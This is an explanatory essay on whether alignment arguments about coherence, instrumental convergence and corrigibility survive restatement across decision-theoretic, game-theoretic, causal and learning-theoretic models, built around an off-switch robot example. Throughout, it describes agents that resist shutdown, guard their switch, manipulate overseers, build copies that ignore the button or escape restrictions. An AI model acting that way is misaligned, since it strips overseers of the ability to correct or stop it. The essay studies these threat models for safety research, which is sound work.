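# Do AI alignment arguments survive translation between formal frameworks?

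## The three arguments, the four formal languages and the test of survival

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend and remain open to correction when they do not. Much of its theory concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about some outcomes and avoid others, and much of that theory rests on three arguments. According to coherence arguments, inconsistent choices are wasteful, so capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility, a probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without manipulating or resisting its overseers, and the worry is that capable agents will lack it unless someone works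 out how to build it in.

People first made these arguments about AI mostly in English. Philosophers and computer scientists have since restated them in formal frameworks, which are mathematical languages for describing agents. Some use decision theory, and others use game theory, causal models or learning theory. Working in any of these frameworks requires settling details that the English version left open, so a theorem's conclusion may depend on one of those details rather than on the argument itself. One way to find out is to restate the argument in another framework and check whether the conclusion still follows.

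### The arguments in plain words

Stephen Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave to AI researchers in March 2008, contains a simple version of the coherence argument. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It will keep driving from city to city, using up time and energy, and never improve its position by its own values.

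Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives an example of the same mistake costing money. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and then for mushroom, both for free. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. The diner has also followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Here, the diner could have kept the slice and the penny.

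Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails, and is offered 0.8 apples if heads and 0.8 apples if tails in exchange for one apple now. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands. Yudkowsky claims more generally that an agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. In a footnote he concedes that his demonstrations are not proofs, only intuitive reasons to think that proofs ought to exist.

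Omohundro argues that a capable AI will end up coherent because it can rewrite itself. Under markets and natural selection, agents suffer only for the weaknesses that some competitor currently exploits, but a self-modifying AI will look for every possible weakness and remove those it can fix without too much effort. Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is less sure. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of tidying them up. On this view, the pressure towards coherence depends on who else is around and what they offer, so a formal model has to specify both.

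Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument for instrumental convergence to the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot plays no chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. His earlier paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, protecting one's utility function from modification, and acquiring resources. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

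Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. Some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The claim covers most goals, not all, and Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives a rough test for "most". Of all the short computer programs that could serve as workable utility functions, at least 90% must have a best plan of the given type. The entry also warns against comparing a plan with doing nothing. Buying a plane ticket for $20,000 gets a traveller to San Francisco, but it is not a good strategy when somebody else sells the ticket for $400.

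David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), objects to the "so" in Bostrom's sentence. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with a goal, that agents will pursue power, and the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money, for example, would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because robbery would violate his other values. Anyone who formalises instrumental convergence therefore needs to say which of these claims the formal version proves. This matters for the power-seeking theorems, which count how many goals favour keeping options open.

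Coherence supplies a maximiser and convergence gives it a reason to stay switched on. Corrigibility is the attempt to take that reason away. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), set out four informal criteria:

1. The agent at least puts up with its programmers' efforts to change it or switch it off, and ideally helps.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
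3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It keeps the programmers able to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents, which must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues expect trouble because an agent maximising some utility function U will usually get more U if it carries on maximising U. This holds even if the agent learns that its programmers meant something else, since their correction would still mean less U. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would help much, because the agent would keep its incentive and look for ways of influencing people that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. They are also sceptical of making the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent told to maximise human satisfaction, and unsure what satisfies humans, has reason to find out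 whether opiates or stimulants work better, but no reason to let anyone stop it from handing them out. This last point is disputed, because in a well-known game theory model an uncertain robot does have a reason to defer.

To make the question tractable, they narrowed it to the shutdown problem, which is to design a competent agent that shuts down on command and does not try to influence whether the command comes. They then wrote five requirements for the agent's utility function. It must favour shutting down when someone presses the button. It must give the agent no incentive to prevent the press, and none to cause it. It must favour building other agents only to the extent that they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it must lead the agent to pursue its ordinary goal, which rules out an agent that never does anything.

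The list of five omits the requirement that the agent repair a broken button, and it narrows the ban on manipulation to manipulation that concerns the button. These simplifications are reasonable, but they show how a translation can change its subject even within a single paper.

### One robot, four drawings

A small example makes the differences between the languages easier to see. A robot has planned an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching the robot off is worth 0. The example does not specify what the robot is trying to achieve, whether the human can tell a good action from a bad one, or whether the robot can interfere with the switch.

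A decision theorist represents each option as a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Acting is the lottery (+10 with probability 0.6, −10 with probability 0.4), and switching off is the lottery (0 with probability 1). Arbital's *Coherence theorems* summarises the central theorem, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which places four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the diner's. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change smoothly. Independence requires that mixing the same extra lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever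 lottery has the higher sum of p(x)·u(x) over its outcomes x.

Acting is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 to the human, but the theorem doesn't require the robot's u to match the human's numbers. The robot is also the only decision-maker, so the human's use of the switch is treated as a chance event, whose probability may depend on what the robot did earlier. Soares and colleagues use such a model, in which the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. For longer sequences of decisions, theorists often use a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by its actions and collects a discounted sum of rewards. "Off" is then a state the agent cannot leave.

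In game theory the human is a player. Each player has available moves, some information, and a payoff for every way the game can end. A strategy is a plan covering every situation in which the player might have to move. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the off-switch game the robot chooses whether to act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. Writing the example as a game means deciding who knows whether the action is worth +10 or −10, and whether the robot and human receive the same payoff. The 0.6 and 0.4 become the beliefs of a player who doesn't know which it is. The human now has reasons for choosing what to do after the robot waits, and the robot has to anticipate them.

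Causal modellers draw arrows. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with nodes for decisions and utilities as well as chance events. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), describe a shutdown problem as any such graph that contains the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is the robot's early behaviour, H is the human's request, D₂ is the robot's response to the request, S is whether the robot shuts down, and U is the human's utility. The example also needs a node W for the worth of the action, with an arrow to U and, if the human can judge the action, another to H. Separating D₂ from S allows for a robot that agrees to shut down but cannot, perhaps because it has already built copies of itself that ignore the button.

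The graph adds interventions to a table of probabilities. The intervention do(H = 0) replaces whatever normally determines H with a fixed request to shut down. Setting a variable is different from observing it. If the human tends to press the button when the action is bad, observing a press raises the probability of −10 above 0.4. Intervening to press the button leaves that probability at 0.4, because the press then gives no information about W. A question about incentives becomes a question about whether a path of influence runs from the robot's early behaviour, through the human's request, to something the robot is maximising.

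A learning theorist would start by withholding the 0.6. The robot does not know how often its actions turn out well, and it has to find out over many rounds. The theorist measures its performance by regret, the gap between what the learner earns and what the best policy would have earned:

regret after T rounds = (best policy's expected total) − (learner's expected total).

If the only policies for comparison are "always act" and "always stay off", the best one earns +2 a round on average, and a robot that stays off for 100 rounds has a regret of 200. Including policies that consult the human first may raise the standard of comparison. Guarantees typically say that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The example doesn't quite fit this setting, because rounds make sense only if the robot gets another try. A robot that stays off after a shutdown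 learns nothing further, and some actions worth −10 leave nobody able to continue. The theorist also has to decide where the robot's reward signal comes from, which the story about the switch doesn't specify.

### What can happen to an argument in translation

Biologists faced this problem in the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Richard Levins observed that even flexible models contain artificial assumptions, so it can be unclear whether a result comes from a model's essentials or its simplifications. He proposed studying the same question with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. When the models led to the same result, he called it a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers of science call this method robustness analysis.

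Levins's own example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. His first model had two distinct habitats. His second had a continuous range of environments and a fixed total fitness that a species could spread across them. Both gave the expected result, but Levins noticed that in both he had looked for the best possible population and ignored genetics. So he built a third model, with one gene in two variants, and the main result still held.

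He also gave an example that did not survive. In the standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase, and K the size its environment can support. The equation yields the result that a high r means a smaller average population. Levins traced this to an accident. In the equation a high r speeds up growth when the population is below K, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is above K, and nobody had meant r to stand for that. Subtract a term px for deaths from outside predators and the result can reverse. With K constant and r greater than p, the population now settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

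We can call that first result an artifact of a formalism, meaning a conclusion that depends on a modelling choice the informal argument gives no reason to make. It is one of several possible outcomes, good or bad, of translating an alignment argument from one formal language to another.

In the best case, the conclusion follows in the new language from counterparts of the original premises. Often it follows only with an added premise. In Thorstad's bank robbery example, "power would help" implies "the agent will pursue power" only if nothing else the agent values would keep it from doing so. Finding such a premise does not refute the argument, but it gives critics and defenders a specific claim to debate.

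An argument can also become trivial, which is easy to miss because the theorem stays true. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. The robot therefore maximises some utility function whether it obeys its switch or smashes it, and so does the agent driving in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, if it likes driving. Unless someone restricts what utilities may depend on, "this agent maximises expected utility" excludes no behaviour.

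In the remaining case, every premise has a counterpart in the new model, but the conclusion fails or reverses. For example, a robot that guarded its switch in the old model leaves it alone in the new one.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued that agreement among models proves rather little. If one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But Levins was talking about models that are all false in some respect, and their agreement may reflect a false assumption they share. Comparing models with each other is also no substitute for comparing them with the world. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins stood by the claim that an inference is more reliable when several models jointly support it.

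Later defenders of robustness analysis claimed less for it. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) treats a robust theorem as a conditional: if a core structure is present, a result will follow, other things being equal. Observation must establish whether the structure is present in a given case. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni made a similar case for economics in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). To make the mathematics manageable, economic modellers add assumptions they know to be false, and varying those assumptions shows whether the result depends on them. This check is modest but useful, and it does not refute Orzack and Sober's point about the shared core.

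The point also applies to coherence. Yudkowsky appeals to robustness to support his confidence in expected utility, comparing the many coherence theorems to spotlights shining on the same structure. But von Neumann and Morgenstern assume completeness, which means that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument, starts with a numerical utility for every outcome in Arbital's version. Both theorems therefore exclude agents that cannot rank some pairs of outcomes, so their agreement is no evidence about such agents.

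Similarly, the agent in each of the four languages usually maximises something, whether a utility, a payoff, the sum at some utility nodes or a reward. If all four led to a robot that guards its switch, that would be good reason to think the conclusion does not depend on whether one treats the human as a chance event, a player, a node in a graph or a source of reward. The agreement would give no reason to think that real AI systems maximise anything, which Thorstad notes many of these arguments take for granted. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if the robot defers in one model and resists in another, some difference between the models is responsible, and one can look for it without first showing that they are independent.

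## Theorems about turning one formalism into another

For a few pairs of formal languages, someone has already proved what a translation preserves and which extra premises it needs. For example, connecting two of the arguments above requires an assumption about time, because coherence theorems end with a utility function, while the best-known theorems about power-seeking start with an agent collecting rewards in a Markov decision process, and utility doesn't translate into reward without that assumption.

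### From preferences to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many practitioners accept Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

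The construction starts from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of transitions, each consisting of an observation followed by an action. If an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, there is a utility u(h) for every history h. Turning u into a reward is then easy and requires no further axiom. After each step, the agent receives the change in u as its reward, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so the full history has to be remembered. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition.

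For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call Temporal γ-Indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which transition t happens first and lottery A follows, and let γ(t), a number from 0 to 1, be the discount attached to t. For all A, B and t, the agent must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B

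1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

In the easiest case to picture, γ(t) = 1 and a fair coin decides which of two histories the agent gets. The transition t must come before one of them, and the agent must be indifferent to which history t delays, even if it likes one far more than the other.

The reward follows in two lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define r(t) as u(t). Then put a single history h in place of A and the empty history in place of B, take utilities, and multiply through by 1 + γ(t):

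u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

The value of a history is the reward for its first transition plus the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any agent maximising such a sum satisfies all five axioms. Because the discount factor γ can differ between transitions, the result covers discounted sums, tasks that end, and long-run averages.

To see what the axiom excludes, compare two continuations A and B after the same transition:

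u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

Since γ(t) is never negative, earlier events cannot reverse which of two continuations is better. But people want this reversal in a robot with an off switch. Shutting down should be better than working if someone has pressed the switch, and worse if no one has. If the robot's later observations do not show whether anyone pressed the switch, no Markov reward captures this preference. An easy fix is to add a light that stays on after a press. Every later observation then includes the light, so the reward can favour shutting down when it is on and working when it is off. Whether a reward can encode obedience therefore depends on what the modeller counts as part of an observation, which informal accounts of corrigibility leave open.

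The four older axioms exclude some goals too. Suppose a robot must produce as much as possible while keeping the chance of harm at or below 10%. Plan A produces 5 units with a 5% risk, and plan B produces 10 units with a 15% risk, so the robot should prefer A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays off, which produces nothing and harms nobody. B's risk drops to 7.5%, which is within the limit, and its average output is 5 units, compared with 2.5 for A. The robot should now prefer B, which violates independence because the coin toss added the same chance of staying off to both plans. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to a limit on another, and show that continuity can fail as well. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), completeness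 means that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that cannot be compared with each other. A theorem about reward maximisers therefore does not automatically apply to a robot with a hard limit on risk, or to one with two goals it cannot rank.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) asked whether a designer who knows the environment and the behaviour she wants can always write a Markov reward that produces it. She might describe the task as a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each state), a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of the paths an agent can take. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

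Their main example has two states and two actions, and the designer wants the agent to act differently in the two states. In an off-switch version, the button is either up or down, and the robot shows either a green or a red lamp, which has no effect on the button. The overseers want the colour to differ between the two states so that they can see the robot has noticed a press, but they don't care which colour means which. They accept GR (green when up, red when down) and RG, and reject GG and RR.

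Let d(up) and d(down) be the expected discounted number of steps the robot spends in each state. These are the same for all four policies, because the lamp does not affect the button. The value V of a policy is d(up) times the reward r for its colour when the button is up, plus d(down) times the reward for its colour when the button is down. Now add up the two acceptable policies:

V(GR) + V(RG) = d(up)·[r(up, green) + r(up, red)] + d(down)·[r(down, red) + r(down, green)].

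V(GR) + V(RG) and V(GG) + V(RR) contain the same four terms, so the two sums are equal. If GR and RG were each worth more than both GG and RR, the first sum would be larger. So no Markov reward ranks both acceptable policies, GR and RG, above the other two.

Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount or the transitions still leaves this task without a suitable reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their fifth axiom, because the right colour after a press depends on the colour shown before it. They note later work that removes the problem by enlarging the state, which here would mean recording the earlier colour in the state and rewarding a change. The overseers could also choose a code themselves. A reward for GR alone is trivial to write, and the difficulty arises only because they left the choice to the robot.

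In computer experiments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that, given the environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, so a reward that works for a robot in the laboratory may not work where the robot is later used.

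Another of their examples matters more for corrigibility. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches always earn the same reward, so no reward can favour one over the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that preferences between policies must follow from the histories those policies produce. But corrigibility is a disposition, and it includes what the robot would do if someone pressed the button. If nobody ever presses it, a robot that would obey and a robot that would smash the button produce identical histories. To reward the difference, a designer has to make sure the button is sometimes pressed.

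Some alignment arguments can avoid Markov rewards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) criticises earlier power-seeking theorems for assuming a discounted sum of separate rewards. He restates instrumental convergence in finite decision trees, where the agent may have any utility function over final outcomes. An outcome can include the path that led to it, so this version doesn't need the fifth axiom, though it still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

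### From game trees to causal graphs

Game theorists usually draw a game with several moves as a tree. A player or chance moves at each node, each path ends in payoffs, and an information set groups the nodes a player can't tell apart. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, replaced the nodes with variables. Their diagrams are influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker, and an arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when making it. One can work out from the arrows whether a player needs to consider another's decision rule to choose well, which often makes it possible to split a large game into smaller ones and solve them in sequence.

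In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) gave procedures for converting trees into diagrams and back. They proved that, apart from choices in situations that can never arise, each strategy in one has a counterpart in the other with the same expected payoffs. The equilibria therefore match in both directions. So do the trembling-hand perfect equilibria, a stricter kind that allows for every player having a small chance of making mistakes.

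Every subgame perfect equilibrium of a game's diagram is also one in its tree, but a subgame perfect equilibrium of the tree may not be one in the diagram. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's strategy remains a best response in every part of the game that stands on its own, which rules out empty threats. Some of these independent parts can be visible in the diagram but not in the tree, so the diagram can expose more threats as empty. An argument that a robot behaves well because the human threatens to switch it off could therefore pass the test of subgame perfection in the tree and fail it in the diagram of the same game.

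Strategies and payoffs carry over well to a game tree, but the tree does not fully determine the effects of interventions. If the human in the off-switch game can judge the robot's action, the tree has two nodes after the robot waits, one where the human decides about a good action and one where the human decides about a bad one. These nodes belong to different information sets, but both involve the same button. Cutting the button's wire would stop it working at both nodes, and nothing in the tree shows this. Hammond and colleagues call a group of nodes that represent the same thing in the world an "intervention set", and the modeller has to add that grouping to the tree.

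Counterfactuals depend even more on how someone draws the tree. Suppose the human presses the button 40% of the time, whatever the robot does. On one occasion the robot waited and the human pressed. Would the human have pressed if the robot had acted instead? In a tree where the human moves first, the press comes before the change and stays fixed, so the answer is yes. In a tree where the robot moves first, the usual procedure resamples the human's move, so the answer is "with probability 40%". Yet each combination of moves has the same probability in both trees. Questions about manipulation also compare what the human did with what the human would otherwise have done, so a bare game tree is poorly suited to defining manipulation. Hammond and colleagues remedy this by moving all the randomness to the top of the tree and letting players choose deterministically from there.

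The diagrams also need an addition to handle interventions on players who react. Hammond and colleagues give every decision rule its own node, which distinguishes changing the game before the players choose their strategies from changing it afterwards. In their example, half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm's hiring system can use only whether a worker went to university. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. If someone secretly forces every worker to attend, the workers' average payoff can be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on how the system already treats graduates. If the firm knows in advance, it also knows that a degree no longer helps distinguish hard workers from lazy ones.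 Hiring then gains the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting loses it 0.5, so it hires everyone, and the workers' average payoff is 3.5.

The same distinction applies to tests of the robot. A robot that has decided to wait for the human will still wait if someone secretly disconnects the button, but it may choose differently if it learns about the disconnection before deciding. "What happens if the button fails?" could refer to either case, and an ordinary game tree does not show which one the modeller means.

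Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that multi-agent influence diagrams cannot in general represent players who disagree about which game they are playing. For example, a robot may think it is in a test while its overseers think they have deployed it. The equivalence between the diagrams and trees does not help with such cases until someone extends the diagrams.

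There is also a direct translation from decision theory to causal models. According to *Subjective Causality* (2024), if an agent's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, we can derive from them a causal model, probabilities and utilities under which the agent maximises expected utility. One more axiom makes the causal model unique. The arrows can therefore describe the robot's own beliefs about what causes what, which may be wrong. The result covers only a single decision, and the paper leaves sequences of decisions for later work.

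### From one choice to a sequence

A decision theory for single actions can have more than one extension to sequences of actions. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good things are likely to be given that the agent takes it, while causal decision theory evaluates it by what the action would bring about. This is the difference between observing a variable and setting it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to agents that act, observe the result and act again. It gives one natural extension of the causal theory but two of the evidential theory, because an evidential agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole policy as evidence.

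A small example shows that the choice matters. Suppose 40% of robots of a certain type are sound and the rest have a hidden flaw. On Monday a robot can submit to an inspection, which is worth +10 to a sound robot and −10 to a flawed one, or decline, which is worth 0. On Tuesday a human asks it to shut down, and ignoring the request is worth 1 point. Half of these robots plan to obey, and 70% of those are sound. Of the half that plan to ignore the request, only 10% are sound. Submitting to the inspection is no evidence of whether a robot is sound.

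| Plan | Only the next action counts as news | The whole plan counts as news |
|---|---|---|
| Submit, then obey | −2 | +4 |
| Submit, then ignore | −1 | −7 |
| Decline, then obey | 0 | 0 |
| Decline, then ignore | +1 | +1 |

A robot that treats only its next action as evidence gives itself a 40% chance of being sound, so it declines the inspection. A robot that treats its whole plan as evidence submits, because planning to obey raises its chance of being sound to 70%. The causal theory agrees with the left-hand column. Setting an action gives no information about the flaw, so the causal theory gives the same answer whether the robot sets its actions one at a time or all at once.

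On Tuesday the inspection is over, so the plan no longer has any news value. Both evidential theories now recommend that the robot ignore the request unless it has bound itself to obey. The robot in the right-hand column may therefore submit because of a plan that it will not carry out. Anyone who claims that evidential agents accept shutdown has to specify which extension they mean and whether the agent can commit itself in advance.

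### Models too rich to solve

All these translations concern small models. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether any model simple enough to analyse could test the larger argument about AI risk. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They break a standard argument for it into steps and work out what a model must contain to test each one, without taking a position on whether the hypothesis is true.

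The argument is as follows. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts like "human" and "happy" are hard to define in physical terms. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take the world apart for resources, and humans depend on that world. Restrictions on the agent will fail, because it can work through people, build copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

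A model that tests this argument cannot have "help" and "harm" as ready-made actions. Almost everything in it must be modifiable, and some of its outcomes must represent extinction. It must also contain at least one of the escape routes: other agents that respond flexibly, the possibility of self-copying, restrictions that physically exist in the environment, or dynamics unknown to the designer. The modeller must have tried to represent reality reasonably accurately. A rigorous theoretical analysis also needs a model simple enough that an outstanding team of experts could find strategies and prove them near-optimal.

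Simple Markov decision processes and some kinds of poker pass that last test but lack the other features. The real world fails it, though it has all the others. Since each feature seems to make a model harder to analyse, Kovarik and colleagues suggest that no manageable model may have them all. Experiments can't easily replace such a model, because the most informative ones might require building the dangerous system. Current scientific methods might then be unable to detect the risk, if it exists.

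The conditions are useful even to someone who doubts that conclusion. In many off-switch models, the switch is a rule of the game and has no physical parts the robot could reach. These models can show whether uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer, but not whether it would find a way around the switch.

The step from "each feature adds difficulty" to "no usable model has them all" is a conjecture, which Kovarik and colleagues present as a possibility. The demand for near-optimal strategies is also stricter than many proofs need. The lamp argument above shows that every possible Markov reward fails, and it does so without finding the best policy for any of them. A theorem about a rich environment could likewise prove that all good strategies share some property, such as keeping the robot switched on, without identifying the strategies.

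Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers might divide the question into parts and study each in a simpler model. Most of the theory already proceeds this way, but it works only if the results still hold when the parts are combined. One model may show that an agent gains by acquiring resources, and another that a capable agent can get past its restrictions. If the first agent wants resources only because its model has no overseers, and the second escapes only because its designer gave it a reason to, the two results do not show that a single agent would do both.

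## Coherence: proofs from preference axioms and from exploitation

Two kinds of proof support the coherence argument. Representation theorems start from conditions on preferences and show that any agent meeting them acts as if it maximises expected utility. Exploitation arguments start from an agent that breaks one of the conditions and describe a series of offers that would leave it worse off by its own standards. Neither kind is enough alone, because a representation theorem doesn't show that an agent has reason to meet the conditions, and an exploitation argument usually defends only one condition at a time.

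### Building a utility function out of preferences

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem constructs a utility function for the robot with the off switch by comparing outcomes with lotteries. The best outcome, a good action, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, a bad action, gets 0. To find the utility of being off, we compare it with a lottery that has probability p of the good action and 1 − p of the bad one. The robot prefers the lottery when p is 1 and being off when p is 0. If its preferences are complete and continuous, it is indifferent at some p in between. If that p is 0.7, then u(off) = 0.7. Every other outcome gets a utility in the same way.

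Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with the good-or-bad lottery that the robot finds equivalent. This reduces every lottery to a single probability of the good action, which is its expected utility, and the robot prefers the lottery with the higher probability. The planned action has a 0.6 chance of being good, so this robot would rather be off, although acting is better by the human's numbers.

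Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem does something similar for an agent that ranks propositions about the world, including propositions about its own actions. Both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Without completeness, the search for p can fail. Suppose the robot prefers the lottery when p is above 0.8 and being off when p is below 0.4, but has no preference in between. This is a preferential gap, not indifference. An indifferent robot would prefer the lottery after any slight improvement, but this robot still has no preference when p rises from 0.6 to 0.65. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person with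 no preference between them would probably still have none if a dollar were added to the egg.

This test shows a gap only under some assumptions. A robot with complete but intransitive preferences could be indifferent between the album and both versions of the egg while preferring the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. They add that the tests need not show any problem for rational choice, and that any such problem arguably arises only when the preferences are complete.

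Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms and found that preferences satisfying the rest can be represented by a convex set of expected utilities. The agent prefers one option to another when every expected utility in the set ranks it higher. For our robot, the set includes a utility function for every value of u(off) from 0.4 to 0.8. So an agent that satisfies the other axioms still resembles a utility maximiser, but it has a set of utility functions instead of the single one in the theorem.

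### Arguments from sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee it a loss. An agent that assigns a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails is vulnerable to one. An agent is vulnerable to another if it plans to update its beliefs by some rule other than conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities it had previously assigned conditional on the new evidence.

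Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the human will press the switch, and a 60% chance, given a press, that its planned action is bad, but it plans to lower that 60% to 40% once it sees a press. It will pay 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 if the action is bad, with a refund if the human doesn't press. After a press, it will sell the ticket for 0.4, losing 0.2. It will also accept an even-odds bet that wins it 0.1 if the human presses and loses it 0.1 otherwise. In total, the robot loses 0.1 whether or not the human presses.

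Dutch book arguments constrain only an agent's beliefs. A robot that updates perfectly could still have any preferences about its switch, or have preferential gaps, so these arguments can't establish that it maximises expected utility.

Money pumps target preferences. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more does not show irrationality. This requirement defeats the simplest pump. The diner described earlier prefers mushroom pizza to onion, onion to pineapple, and pineapple to mushroom. The diner holds mushroom and knows that three offers are coming: to swap it for pineapple, then for onion, then for mushroom again at the cost of a penny. Working backwards, the diner sees that accepting onion would lead to paying for mushroom. The diner prefers pineapple to that outcome, and so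 accepts the first swap, declines the second and loses nothing.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers:

1. Pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice and end the trading.
2. If the diner declines, swap the slice for onion and end the trading.
3. If the diner declines again, swap it for pineapple or keep it.

The diner would take pineapple at the last step, and would accept onion at the second step because onion is better than pineapple. The first choice is therefore between ending up with onion and paying a penny to keep mushroom. The diner prefers mushroom by more than a penny and so pays, even though turning down every offer would have kept the mushroom slice for free. Foresight doesn't protect the diner here, and with more rounds the total paid can exceed a million dollars.

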